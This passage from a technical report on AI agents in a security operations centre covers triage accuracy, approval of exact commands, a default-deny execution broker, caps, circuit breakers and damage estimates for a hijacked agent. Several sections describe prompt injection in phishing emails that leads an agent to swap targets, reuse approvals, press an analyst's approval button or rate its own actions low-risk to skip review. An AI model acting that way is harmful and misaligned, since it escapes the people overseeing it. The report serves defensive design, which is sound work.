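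The best model's score of 0.606, reported by Wu and colleagues, may include partial credit. A wrong final answer could still earn 0.4 if it contained the finding from the step just before the answer, and less for findings from earlier steps. The share of fully correct answers was therefore at most 60.6% and probably lower. For the recommendation tier, this means an agent can correctly recognise an attack and still miss the next account or machine. In the finance case, it might propose disabling the employee's account but overlook a second account that the intruder had also entered. An analyst who approved every proposal would then wrongly believe she had contained the attack.

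The agents also depended heavily on existing alerts. In one comparison, GPT-4o scored 0.260 when the database held both raw logs and alerts, 0.213 without the alerts, and 0.459 with only the alerts. Wu and colleagues drew their questions from the alert tables, which partly explains the 0.459. But the drop from 0.260 to 0.213 suggests that an agent does worse on an attack that triggered no detection rule.

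Newer models would probably improve on the worst results of Tsegai and colleagues. In the test by Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.1 scored 0.582, while GPT-4.1, the model Tsegai and colleagues used, scored 0.338. Nobody has shown how much of that gain carries over to triage, and a newer or larger model isn't always better. When Tsegai and colleagues ran their own design on a 300-alert subset, a small open model, Qwen3.5 9B, made as many errors of each kind as GPT-4.1, but Llama 3.1 8B caught only 9.3% of the attacks. On a second simulated attack with 337 alerts, the design missed one of 20 attack alerts and wrongly escalated two harmless ones.

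The effect of these error rates also depends on the share of alerts that come from real attacks, which was 18% in the main test of Tsegai and colleagues. Suppose it is 1% in the invented organisation, or four alerts a day. With the same error rates, the researchers' design would miss an attack alert about once every eight days and escalate eight or nine alerts a day. Fewer than half of the escalated alerts would come from attacks, compared with 95% in the test. Analysts who keep finding nothing in escalated alerts may start to dismiss them too quickly.

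Vendors' claims are harder to use. Microsoft says its agent showed "measurable improvements in triage accuracy and efficiency in controlled evaluations" but gives no figures with that claim. In a blog post, cristinadagamah says the agent typically triages reports within 15 minutes of detection but gives no error rate. Even a claim of 90% accuracy would mean little, because a program that called every reported email harmless would be right more than 90% of the time in most organisations. A buyer should ask what share of real attacks the agent dismissed and whose alerts were used to measure it.

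Small tests can mislead just as easily. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports perfect results for a triage agent on six invented alerts, where the agent caught one more attack than a set of fixed rules. The paper concludes from this test that such agents can reduce missed detections.

The recommendation tier depends on how well a person and an agent work together, and none of these tests measured that. Tsegai and colleagues left the effect on analysts' reviews for future work. Until someone measures it, a team should assume that some proposals will be wrong and that the approval step has to catch them.

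### Approving one exact action

An approval is dangerous if it covers more than the analyst saw. If she clicks "yes" in a chat and the agent then writes the command, she has approved a description, and the agent can still change the target. The approval has to apply to the command itself. For the finance employee's laptop, it could work like this:

1. The case writer submits its proposal. A rule outside the model looks up the operation and the target and finds that one person must approve.
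2. The approval service fixes the parameters and computes a fingerprint, F = H(operation, target, settings, case, expiry). H is a hash function, so changing any parameter produces a different F.
3. The service shows the analyst those parameters, with the evidence below them. It takes the laptop's owner and type from the directory.
4. The service checks that she may isolate workstations herself. If she may not, it sends the request to someone who may.
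5. She approves in the service, with her own sign-in and second factor. The service signs a record that contains F, her name, the time and a number that works only once.
6. The execution broker computes the fingerprint again from the command it is about to send. If it doesn't match F, the approval is void. The broker also checks that the approval hasn't expired, that nobody has used it before and that the analyst still has the right to isolate workstations.
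7. The broker sends the command and logs the result with the approval.

Suppose an instruction hidden in the phishing email makes the agent replace the laptop's identifier with a payment server's after the analyst has approved the action. The fingerprint the broker computes no longer matches the approved one, so the broker refuses the request. If the agent reuses the approval, perhaps to isolate the laptop again after somebody has released it, the broker refuses because the approval's number works only once. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners likewise recommend cryptographic signatures for authorised commands.

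The target has to be a list of specific machines. "Every laptop with this program" may match 20 laptops when the analyst approves the command and 400 when it runs, because the program might be a legitimate update that the support desk is installing that afternoon. The service should convert the description into 20 device identifiers before the analyst approves the command, and any additional laptop would need a new approval.

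The fingerprint protects the command from changes, but an unchanged command can still become a bad idea. If the employee phones back and says she installed the program herself, the parameters are the same and the approval would still pass. Analysts therefore need a way to cancel an approval, and the service should cancel it automatically when somebody closes the case or changes its verdict.

The agent must also be unable to approve its own proposals. An agent that controls a browser in the analyst's session might be able to press the approval button for her. Requiring her to sign in with a physical security key for each approval would prevent this, but would add a few seconds each time. The analyst's comments shouldn't expand the agent's authority either. If she writes "do the same for her manager's laptop", the agent can draft a second proposal, but she still has to approve it separately.

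### Who decides when to ask

Under the agencies' guidance, system designers or operators must decide when an action needs human approval and must not leave that decision to the agent. If an agent may rate its own actions "low risk", it can skip the approval step by mistake or because an attacker has convinced it that an action is routine. The approval rule should therefore depend on facts that software can check, such as the operation, the type of target and the number of machines. A threshold such as "ask when confidence is below 90%" would leave the decision to the agent, because the model produces the confidence figure.

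The agencies also suggest matching the controls to the stakes. Several agents would have to agree to an action with moderate stakes, and a high-stakes action would also need a person's approval. The agencies want a human to review any request to delete logs before it goes ahead. The invented organisation already ensures this by leaving logs to people.

Agreement between agents can help or hurt, depending on what they have to agree on. The five common designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested often disagreed about attacks, even though they shared a model:

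| Rule for combining the five designs | Attack alerts escalated (of 225) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate only if all five agree | 32 | 0 |
| Dismiss only if all five agree | 199 | 143 |

If the organisation required all five agents to agree before escalating an alert, it would miss most attacks. If it instead required them all to agree before dismissing one, it would catch 88% of attacks, far more than any one agent caught alone, but would also send 14% of harmless alerts to analysts. These results come from alerts that nobody had tampered with. If all five agents read the same hidden instruction, they may all follow it, so their agreement can't replace a person's approval of a risky action.

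### Two-person approval

Some actions are too damaging to depend on one person's attention or account. CISA advises requiring a second approver for wiping devices. The invented organisation could apply the same rule whenever an agent proposes to isolate more than five workstations, block a file everywhere or disable an executive's account. Isolating a domain controller isn't on the list because the agent is never allowed to execute it.

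Both people must be authorized to take the action, and both must approve the same fingerprint. If the first approver changes the proposal from six laptops to five, both must approve the new version. An analyst who asked the agent for the proposal shouldn't count as one of the two. The second approver should see the evidence before learning what the first one decided, because knowing that the team lead has already approved the action is a strong temptation not to look closely.

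Two-person approval works best against a stolen account. An intruder who controls one analyst's account can't complete the action without creating or taking over a second one. It protects less against a persuasive mistake by the agent, because both people are reading the same agent-written summary, so at least one of them should open the original records.

Waiting for a second approver can cause a serious delay at night, when only one analyst may be working. The organisation needs a named second approver on call and a named substitute, or one missed call will block the approval. It could also let one person isolate the first five workstations immediately, before the second approver responds. The service must then count all isolations within the hour together, or an agent could avoid the limit by splitting one request for 50 workstations into ten requests for five.

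### Over-trust and approval fatigue

The most detailed figures on how people approve an agent's actions come from software development. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites an early figure from Anthropic that users approved 93% of the prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%.

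A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless because, as Anthropic acknowledges, most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands that a careful user would also approve. The rise from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous, since better models would also give people fewer reasons to refuse.

Anthropic ran a more informative test using commands known to be dangerous, and Hyrax, a software company's blog, reports the results. People stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They stopped about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier, a separate program that judges each command, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its performance didn't decline during a session.

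Anthropic used these findings to justify making its automatic mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The people were also approving coding commands, which arrive far more often than proposals to isolate a laptop. Security analysts might do better with ten proposals a shift and the evidence in front of them. The decline over a session is still a good reason to ask for approval rarely. The classifier's result is a good reason to run an automatic check before a proposal reaches a person, though the check should only be able to reject proposals, never approve them.

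These figures also show that a second tired approver adds little. If each of two people independently caught 13.6% of the bad proposals, together they would catch about 25%, and probably fewer in practice because the same misleading summary would fool both.

Hyrax also reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before starting work, but approve 97% of individual prompts. Hyrax concludes that people read plans carefully and click through prompts by reflex. Users may also reject a plan because they want something different, so the comparison doesn't measure attention directly. The conclusion still fits how analysts work. In the finance case, an analyst can judge one plan to disable the account, end its sessions, remove the phone and isolate the laptop better than four separate requests spread over ten minutes. She should still be able to strike out one action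 and approve the rest.

The team can measure its approvers in the same way. Once or twice a month, it can put a plausible but wrong proposal in the queue, aimed at a test laptop that nobody uses. If analysts keep approving the wrong proposals, the team should cut the number of requests or improve the evidence in them before it blames the analysts. It can also have a colleague recheck a few real approvals each week.

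### How much approval a team can afford

People can review the proposed actions, but they can't review everything the agent does:

| What people approve | Number a day | Time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response actions | 30 | 3 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| Verdicts on all alerts | 400 | 3 minutes | 20 hours |
| Every query | 6,000 | 20 seconds | 33 hours |

Approving the 30 actions takes less than a fifth of one analyst's shift. Approving every query would occupy more than four people full time, each making well over a thousand decisions a day. After the first hour, they would be far past 50 prompts, the point at which people in Anthropic's test stopped only about one dangerous command in 20, so their approvals would provide very little checking.

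A team with enough staff should have a person confirm every one of the agent's verdicts at first. At three minutes each, this takes twenty hours, the work of two and a half people, but that is much less than the 300 hours of data fetching that the agent replaces. A team without enough staff should review the verdicts on the alerts with the most at stake and on a random sample of the others.

During a large attack, all 30 of the day's proposals might arrive at once. One approver would deal with ten in the half hour before the rest expired, and an intruder could use that time to reach more machines. The queue should put the most urgent containment first and call in a second approver when more than ten proposals are waiting. Extending the expiry time would only let people approve actions based on older evidence. For a few narrow and easily reversed actions, the organisation may decide that waiting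 for a person is riskier than letting the agent act without approval.

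## Building the execution tier

After the analyst approves isolating the finance employee's laptop, a program has to send the command to the endpoint tool. If the agent did this itself, it would need a credential that can isolate any endpoint. The execution broker, a small piece of ordinary software, holds that credential instead. It can run only the actions on its list, and the agent has to request each one.

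### How the broker handles a request

For the finance employee's laptop, the broker would work through these steps:

1. It receives a structured request from the workstation responder, with the operation, device identifier, case number, duration and any approval. It rejects free text and unknown fields.
2. It checks the responder's identity. If the request carries an approval, it also checks that the approval is valid and covers exactly this command.
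3. It tests the request against a default-deny policy, which refuses anything that no rule expressly allows.
4. It looks up the laptop in the organisation's register of machines, checks that the agent may isolate it, and counts recent isolations.
5. It obtains a credential that lasts five minutes and sends one command from its list. The agent never sees the credential.
6. It asks the endpoint tool whether the laptop is now isolated.
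7. It schedules the laptop's release.
8. It records the request, the decision and the result in a log that the agent can't alter.

The checks have to run for every request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a central service that decides on each request as it arrives.

Step 6 matters because a response tool may accept a command while the laptop is asleep. The broker would receive a success message, and the analyst would believe she had cut off an intruder who was still connected. If the laptop isn't isolated after five minutes, the broker should alert her. The broker could also crash between steps 5 and 7 and leave the laptop isolated with no release time. To guard against this, it should save the planned release before it sends the command. A second program can then look for isolated laptops with no release time.

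The agencies advise running agents in environments where they cannot write to logs. The broker does need to write to the log, but its account should only be able to add entries, and somebody outside the team that runs the agent should administer the storage. The log should include refused requests, since repeated refusals may be the first sign that someone has hijacked the agent.

Anyone who controls the broker can isolate any machine, so the broker belongs in Tier 0 with the domain controllers. It shouldn't contain a language model or read case notes. If its policy service stops responding, the broker should refuse every request, because attackers would otherwise have a reason to take the service down. Analysts should use the endpoint tool's own console until the service recovers.

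### A policy for isolating a workstation

A default-deny policy for the workstation responder could be as short as this:

```
default: refuse and log

n = isolations in the past 60 minutes, including this one
u = unattended isolations in the past 24 hours, including this one

allow isolate(device, case, minutes) when
    caller is the workstation responder
    and the circuit breaker has not tripped
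    and the register lists device as a workstation
    and device is not on the exclusion list
    and minutes <= 240
    and n <= 50
    and ( two people have approved this command
          or one person has approved it and n <= 5
          or the detection is on the unattended list
             and n <= 2 and u <= 6 )
```

The team should leave out the last two lines at first because they let the agent act without approval. Every other value comes from the register, the approval service or the broker's own records. The detection has to come straight from the endpoint tool, because if the agent supplied it, an attacker could use a phishing email to make the agent report whichever detection allows the action.

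Rittenhouse and Johnson, whose guidance Help Net Security covers, describe default-deny at the tool call, which blocks any action that no rule allows, as the most critical design pattern for securing agents. It works even when the model misbehaves or an attacker's text misleads it. For organisations with many agents, they suggest using Cedar or Open Policy Agent to evaluate the rules. A list of forbidden actions would be easier to write, but the agent could use any action a vendor added to its product until somebody forbade it.

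Default-deny fails when a rule allows too much. The policy above relies on the register, so if someone has recorded a payment server as a workstation, the agent can isolate it. A rule that checked for "WS" in the device's name would be worse, because nothing prevents a server's name from containing it. The team should keep a set of test requests that the policy must deny, such as isolating each of the 12 domain controllers, and run them after every change to the policy or the register. Changing the policy should require two people, neither of them working through an agent.

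### Targets the agent may not touch

The exclusion list should cover domain controllers, emergency accounts and security tools. Emergency accounts are administrator accounts that an organisation keeps for when normal sign-in fails. If an agent disabled them along with the ordinary administrator accounts, there might be nobody left who could sign in and reverse the mistake. The security tools include the log platform, the approval service and the account the broker runs under. If an agent disabled the broker's account, it could no longer undo its own actions.

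Excluding a target from an agent's actions also protects an intruder who takes it over. Microsoft lets customers exclude users, devices and internet addresses from Defender's automatic response but advises against it, because each exclusion weakens the protection. The agent won't disable an emergency account that an intruder has taken over, so any sign-in to one should alert a person immediately. It is still right to exclude these targets, because a person can disable an emergency account in a minute but may need days to recover from losing all of them.

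The exclusion list can also miss indirect routes. An agent that is barred from isolating a domain controller could still block the controller's IP address or cut off the machine that hosts it. The broker should therefore apply one exclusion list to all its operations, and that list should include the systems that the excluded targets depend on.

Other automation doesn't pass through the broker. Defender's automatic attack disruption contains users and devices without a person's approval, and it doesn't check the broker's list. Its settings are also easy to misread. According to Microsoft, attack disruption can still act without manual approval on a device group set to the "Semi" automation level. A team that wants to protect a server from both the agent and Defender has to enter the exclusion in the broker's list and in Defender.

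### Caps, expiry and rollback

A cap limits how many machines the agent can isolate before someone notices a mistake. It should count isolations over the past 60 minutes rather than by clock hour. With a cap of five per clock hour, the agent could isolate five laptops at 9:59 and five more at 10:01. The broker also has to reserve a place in the count before it sends each command, or two simultaneous requests could both take the last place.

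An hourly cap does little to contain a mistake that the agent repeats slowly. At two unattended isolations an hour, the agent could cut off 124 laptops over a 62-hour weekend. The policy's limit of six in any 24 hours reduces that to 18. The organisation isolates fewer than one workstation a day on average, so the limit should rarely restrict normal use.

The cap has a real drawback in a large attack, because ransomware could reach hundreds of laptops while the agent may isolate only two by itself. Raising the cap during large attacks would also raise it for an attacker who imitates one, so a person should decide whether to isolate the third laptop. One analyst can approve up to five isolations alone, and a second approver can raise the total to 50. Beyond that, the team should work directly in the endpoint tool. Approved isolations also count toward n, so the agent usefully stops acting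 alone once analysts have approved two in an hour, when somebody is already awake to decide.

An isolated laptop is reconnected automatically after at most four hours, so that a mistake nobody notices doesn't keep an employee offline all weekend. But if the threat is real, this also reconnects the intruder. The broker should page an analyst half an hour before an unattended isolation ends, and an analyst who confirms the threat should be able to remove the time limit. If nobody answers, the organisation has to choose between keeping an employee offline, possibly by mistake, and reconnecting a laptop that may be infected. For a few high-risk detections, it should keep the laptop offline. Before releasing any laptop, the broker must also check that an analyst hasn't isolated it for another reason.

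Rollback needs testing under the conditions where it's likely to fail. A release command that reaches a laptop in the office may not reach a home worker's laptop behind a full VPN tunnel. The team could isolate and release one test laptop at home and one in the office each month, and 50 test machines together once a year. It should also test the release after revoking the agent's credentials. If the scheduled undo uses the same credentials, it will fail when the team suspends a faulty agent, and every machine the agent isolated will stay offline.

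### The circuit breaker

A circuit breaker suspends the agent when its behaviour crosses a set threshold. Rittenhouse and Johnson want the breaker to act without waiting for a person, because an agent, unlike a person, won't stop to reconsider when warned. In the invented organisation, the breaker could trip after one request to isolate an excluded target, three refused requests in an hour, or two isolations in a week that analysts judged wrong.

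Rittenhouse and Johnson describe four kinds of containment that should start together:

- Revoke the agent's credentials and suspend its sessions.
- Block its outgoing connections.
- Disable its tools and preserve its current state for investigators.
- Restrict its access to data and log its activity in more detail.

The broker should also cancel requests that are waiting to run, since revoking a credential doesn't recall a command that has already reached the endpoint tool. Scheduled releases should continue. Only a person should be able to switch the agent back on.

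Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend collecting at least 30 days of normal activity before tuning detection rules for an agent. That suits the readers, which run 6,000 queries a day. The workstation responder would produce only about 20 isolations in 30 days, far too few to establish what is normal, so a person should set its thresholds as fixed numbers.

An attacker might trip the breaker on purpose. For example, text in an email could make the agent ask to isolate a domain controller. The broker would refuse and the breaker would trip, which would stop the agent. The organisation should accept this loss, because an agent that follows such text is unsafe to leave running, but must page an analyst at once. The attacker gains much more if the organisation relies on the agent to isolate machines, so analysts should regularly practise working without it.

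### The Microsoft Entra lockouts

On 18 April 2025, Microsoft found that it had been recording some users' refresh tokens in its internal logs, where it normally stores only information about the tokens. It invalidated them as a precaution. Doing so also generated false alerts in Entra, Microsoft's identity directory, that these users' credentials might have leaked, and some of the users were locked out. Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) quotes this explanation from Microsoft's support staff. Its writer had been blocked from Teams that Saturday morning.

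Microsoft later confirmed to a reporter that it had "inadvertently generated security alerts", according to TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts*. One administrator quoted there had about half a dozen blocked accounts, all with a second login factor. Neither article gives a total. Microsoft dated the alerts to 20 April, but the writer's logs show the change to his account at 05:01 UTC on 19 April.

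No AI agent caused the lockouts, but they show that a response system acting on a faulty source can make many mistakes at once. If a similar fault flagged 2% of the invented organisation's 8,000 accounts, an agent that disabled every flagged account would lock out 160 people. With a cap of five an hour, it would lock out five people before an analyst had to approve any more. The other 155 requests, all pending for the same reason, would strongly suggest that the source was wrong.

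The Office 365 for IT Pros article gives a first-hand account of a user who regained access to his account by resetting his own password. When an account is disabled, its owner usually has to wait for an administrator to restore it. A team that lets an agent respond to leaked-credential alerts should therefore prefer the action that the user can reverse.

### The wiping of Stryker's devices

The attackers who hit Stryker in March 2026 used management permissions legitimately granted to an administrator, and no AI agent carried out the attack. In a letter of 16 March, Stryker (2026) confirmed that the wipe through Intune had left laptops, mobile devices and virtual servers inoperable.

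Reports differ on how many devices the attack on Stryker wiped. The company's chief executive told investors that it wiped 40,000 laptops, according to Healthcare Dive. The attackers claimed more than 200,000 systems. An unnamed source told BleepingComputer that it was almost 80,000 devices, according to TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices*. The chief executive's figure and the source's could both be right, since the 80,000 may include phones and servers. The source also said that the attackers took over one administrator's account and used it to create a new Global Administrator.

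Fixed Intel, which republished BleepingComputer's report, says the wiping took place between 5:00 and 8:00 a.m. UTC. If the source is right, the attackers wiped about seven devices a second. A cap of 50 an hour would have limited them to about 150 in those three hours, if their new administrator account couldn't change the cap. Some employees also lost personal data because they had enrolled their own phones or computers in the company's system.

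A wipe can't be undone. Healthcare Dive reports that Stryker didn't restore its operations until the first week of April. Its sales grew by 2.6% that quarter, compared with at least 10% in every quarter of the previous year. The company expected to recover the lost sales later in 2026.

Within a week, CISA called for minimal permissions, a second administrator's approval and phishing-resistant sign-in methods. *Best Practices* (2026), from the health sector's threat-sharing body, Health-ISAC, recommends requiring a second approver by default for every destructive command in Intune, including remote wipes. Microsoft also recommends scope tags, which restrict an administrator to certain groups of devices.

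The attackers could reportedly create administrators, so they might have created the second approver themselves, unless the new account could not approve requests or change who could approve them. Petri's *Why Microsoft Intune Belongs in the Tier 0 Identity Control Plane* argues that hardening administrators' access isn't enough and that device management should have the same protection as the directory. The invented organisation therefore puts Intune and its administrators on the exclusion list and never gives the broker permission to wipe a device.

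### When to act without waiting

Most of an agent's actions are much less drastic than a wipe, and waiting for approval can also do harm. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, C_wrong the harm from acting on a false alarm, and C_delay the extra harm from waiting if the threat is real.

Acting immediately does harm only if the alarm is false, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_wrong. Waiting does harm only if the threat is real, so its expected cost is p × C_delay. Acting is cheaper when

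(1 − p) × C_wrong < p × C_delay

Adding p × C_wrong to both sides gives C_wrong < p × (C_wrong + C_delay), and therefore

p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_delay)

With invented costs, the thresholds are:

| Target and wait | C_wrong | C_delay | Act at once if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, half an hour | $200 | $5,000 | About 4% |
| Laptop, three minutes | $200 | $500 | About 29% |
| Domain controller, half an hour | $500,000 | $50,000 | About 91% |

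For the middle row, we assume that the loss grows evenly with time. The row shows why the same agent might reasonably ask for approval during the day, when an analyst answers in three minutes, and act without it at night.

The formula assumes that the approver is always right, that her time costs nothing, and that isolation prevents the whole of C_delay. Charging $5 for each review would lower the laptop's threshold only from 3.8% to 3.75%, but her accuracy matters far more. If approvers stop only a share s of the wrong actions, waiting avoids only that share of C_wrong, and the threshold becomes s × C_wrong / (s × C_wrong + C_delay). In Anthropic's test, people stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, the threshold for a domain controller falls from 91% to 58%. The threshold falls because approval stops so few wrong actions, not because the action is safer, so the team should fix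 the approval step before using such a result to remove it.

The 4% threshold for a laptop would also be impractical. At exactly 4%, 24 of every 25 isolations would be wrong, and staff would soon demand that the agent be switched off, even though those 24 would cost $4,800, slightly less than the $5,000 saved by the correct one. Sasha Slankamenac suggests in IT-Online that leaders might accept one or two wrong actions in a hundred, which someone then reverses by hand. His figure is an average over all actions, not a minimum for each, but it is still far stricter than the formula. A team could start near it and use the formula to check whether it is being too cautious.

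The hardest number to obtain is p. The team should estimate it from its own record of how often each detection turned out to be real, but this works only if nobody is deliberately triggering the detection. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) warns that an attacker can trigger high-confidence detections so that an automated defence disables the organisation's own access. Defender's automatic response disabled all 18 accounts in Enriquez's test network, including the local domain administrator, according to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026).

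This is a good reason to keep domain controllers on the exclusion list even when a detection has been right 95% of the time. That record comes from ordinary attacks, and an attacker who wants the organisation to cut off its own domain controller would trigger the most trusted detection. The formula also treats each decision separately, but the Entra alerts were wrong for a shared reason. In such a batch, the expected loss from the second action depends heavily on whether the first was a mistake.

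### The dispute over unattended response

The main argument for letting software respond without human approval is speed. Microsoft describes a typical ransomware attack in which the intruder encrypted hundreds of devices within minutes. An analyst who needs perhaps ten minutes to reach her desk and three more to read a proposal would be too late to save many of them. Slankamenac applies the same argument to isolating a single laptop or blocking a known malicious domain, saying that early detection achieves little if the response then waits for approval.

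Darktrace, which sells an automated response product, describes a customer who had set the product to wait for human confirmation. An attack in the early hours succeeded, probably because nobody was there to confirm. Darktrace says its product would have prevented the attack entirely if it had been free to act. Nobody can test that claim now, and the company has an interest in making it, but a response that needs approval offers no protection while nobody is there to approve it.

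Automatic containment has also been in use for several years. In an early private trial, Microsoft's system disrupted 38 email fraud attacks at 27 organisations, by the company's own count. That count excludes any innocent users the system cut off, so it can't show whether the benefit outweighed the harm. Microsoft has since added device isolation, which was time-limited and confined to the incident in the preview CSO Online described. The company told CSO Online that opting out of automatic disruption "materially increases risk" and recommended narrow exclusions instead.

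However, this record is for a different kind of software from an agent built on a general language model. Microsoft says attack disruption uses an ensemble of purpose-built models and detectors. A language-model agent can mistake text in a criminal's email for an instruction, and Defender's good record can't be used to estimate how often that would happen. Enriquez's test shows that attackers may also be able to mislead purpose-built detectors, but they have to imitate an attack, which is more work than writing an instruction in an email.

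The main objection to unattended response is that an agent can correctly identify a threat and still choose the wrong action. Priyesh Bansal, who leads identity and security work at the chip company Cerebras, told SC Media (2026) that an agent may not know the business consequences of acting on an anomaly it has correctly identified. In his experience, even a sound fix often has to wait while engineers work out which other systems depend on the one being changed. This applies more to servers than to laptops, but the finance employee's laptop could be the one used to release the month's salaries that afternoon.

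Automatic action can also confuse analysts. Enriquez describes an incident from spring 2025, reported by CSO Online, in which a user entered a password on a phishing site. Within minutes, Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted sign-ins on several devices. The analysts didn't realise Defender was responsible and mistook its actions for a spreading attack, which led to an emergency escalation. The containment worked, but a message naming the program that acted, and why, would have spared them the alarm. The broker should post one in the case immediately.

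The Five Eyes agencies would limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and require prior approval for high-impact actions. Until standards mature, they would put reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency. Rittenhouse and Johnson would also send high-impact actions to a person, whatever the confidence score, but they would let low-impact actions with high confidence scores run unattended.

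The dispute is over whether isolating a laptop, which cuts off one employee for up to four hours, is low-risk enough for an agent to do by itself. Hardly anyone defends letting an agent isolate a domain controller that way. Given the caps and a tested release, isolating a laptop is low-risk for most employees, but not for someone in the middle of a payment run. The exclusion list should therefore allow temporary entries that departments can request in advance.

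The agencies add that organisations should consider simpler tools than agents for repetitive work. If a trusted detection on an ordinary laptop always leads to isolation, the team doesn't need a language model to choose the action. A fixed playbook can send the same request to the broker, under the same caps, and text in an email can't change its decision. The agent can then gather the evidence the analyst needs to decide whether to release the laptop. The organisation should use this arrangement for its first unattended isolations, only at night, and have the agent request approval for everything else.

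## Measuring how much damage the tiers prevent

Separate identities, a query service, an approval step and a broker all cost money and slow the agent down. To decide whether they are worth it, a team can compare the most damage a hijacked agent could do with and without them. The team can work this out from its own permissions, without forecasting how often agents go wrong.

### A limit the team can calculate

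OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an agent's reach in three ways. The reachable surface is everything the agent can access, do or contact. The effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible even when the controls work. The maximum completed effect is the worst outcome the agent can produce before another independent decision.

A team can turn these definitions into a number by adding up the damage from each action *a*:

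D = Σ min(Nₐ, rₐ × t) × cₐ

Nₐ is the number of targets the agent's permissions reach, rₐ is the number it can act on per second, t is the number of seconds until someone stops it, and cₐ is the damage per target. If a cap allows fewer than rₐ × t actions in that time, the cap replaces rₐ × t.

The fix depends on whether an agent would be detected before it has isolated every machine it has permission to isolate. An agent that isolates one workstation a second and is detected after half an hour cuts off 1,800 of the invented organisation's 9,000, so detecting it twice as fast would halve the damage. At the same rate, it would cut off all 12 domain controllers in 12 seconds. No one will detect it that quickly, so the only remedy is to remove its permission to isolate them.

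The agent can also keep acting for longer than a team might expect, because its token can remain valid after shutdown. With a five-minute token, the agent could isolate another 300 workstations, for a total of 2,100.

The result is a worst case. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) instead estimates expected harm by multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its blast radius. Its formula for the probability is 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ, where h is the chance of harm at each step and T is the number of steps before someone reviews the work. According to the paper, h is hard to estimate because harmful actions are rare and attackers work to make past estimates wrong. When h is small, doubling T gives slightly less than double the probability under this formula, not more than double as the paper claims. With h at 0.1%, the probability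 is 9.5% over 100 steps and 18.1% over 200.

Calculating the worst case doesn't require h, but it still requires a damage estimate for each target, and these estimates can't always simply be added together. Losing one of 12 domain controllers may only slow sign-ins, while losing the last one stops them.

Separate caps also leave a gap, since an agent that has used up its five isolations can still disable five accounts. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a single budget for everything an agent does. Each resource has a weight between 0 and 1, which the system deducts from the budget before the action runs. With a budget of 0.5 and a weight of 0.1 for each workstation or account, the agent could act on five of them in total, but never on a domain controller with a weight of 1. The paper proves that an agent can't give a sub-agent more reach than it has itself, because both the permissions and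 the remaining budget can only shrink with each delegation. The proof doesn't protect against wrongly assigned weights, such as too low a weight for the laptop used to pay monthly salaries.

Data exposure needs a separate count because it can't be undone, whereas a disconnected laptop can be reconnected. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. A person can stop a reply from going out by withholding approval, but the agent has already read the records and may be able to disclose them another way. The team can also have little time to intervene. The intruder at Cloudflare copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. For data, the team should count everything the agent can read, unless a cap applies.

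### One hijacked run under four designs

Suppose an attacker's text takes control of one program, which then uses every credential it holds. The program makes one call a second for each kind of action until someone stops it after 30 minutes. Wrongly isolating a workstation or disabling an account costs $200, and isolating a domain controller costs $500,000. For simplicity, all 9,000 endpoints count as workstations.

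| Design | Assumed access | Machines isolated | Accounts disabled | Most damage from changes | Data within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One administrator account | Everything | 1,800 workstations, 12 domain controllers | 1,800 | $6,720,000 | 50.5 million records |
| An analyst's delegated access | All mailboxes and logs, all workstations, ordinary accounts | 1,800 workstations | 1,800 | $720,000 | 50.5 million records |
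| Separate tiers without caps | One identity per program, with a broker that checks only the target | 1,800 workstations | 0 | $360,000 | 50.4 million log entries, plus the text of reported emails |
| Separate tiers with approval and caps | The same identities, five isolations per rolling hour, case-bound reading | 5 workstations | 0 | $1,000 | 1,500 rows |

In the two designs with separate tiers, no single program can do everything listed in that design's row. The isolations listed are those a hijacked workstation responder could carry out, and the data listed is what a hijacked phishing reader could see.

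The figure for the administrator account is too low, because that account can create other administrators. Stopping the agent wouldn't stop an intruder who had already used it to create a new account. Stryker's attackers reportedly did this with the administrator account they took over.

Delegated access excludes the domain controllers only because Defender can restrict an analyst's token to certain device groups. An agent with its own identity may not have that protection. If the broker didn't check targets, a hijacked workstation responder could also isolate the domain controllers and do $6.36 million of damage, almost nine times as much as with delegated access. Giving an agent its own identity without also having the broker check targets may therefore increase the potential damage.

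Separating the tiers only halves the limit, from $720,000 to $360,000, and doesn't lower it at all if the same hostile text misleads both responders. The main benefit of separation is that the phishing reader, the program most exposed to attackers' text, can't isolate anything, so an attacker has to get a proposal through to the responder.

Approval and caps reduce the damage most. The figure of five isolations assumes that an analyst approves everything the agent proposes. If she refuses, no workstations are isolated. If the organisation lets the agent isolate two workstations an hour unattended, the agent can cause at most $400 of damage without approval. If two approvers are deceived, the total could rise to 50 workstations, or $10,000.

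Thirty minutes may be optimistic. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026), 58% of organisations surveyed said that detecting and responding to an incident with an AI agent takes five hours or longer. In five hours, the uncapped responder would isolate every workstation, at a cost of $1.8 million, while the capped one would isolate 25, at a cost of $5,000. A cap is therefore most valuable to a team that doesn't know how quickly it would notice an incident.

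The data column has a similar weakness. A reader could take 1,500 rows from one case, but the organisation opens about eight cases in half an hour. If planted text influenced all of them, the readers could collect about 12,000 rows.

### Permissions that are dangerous together

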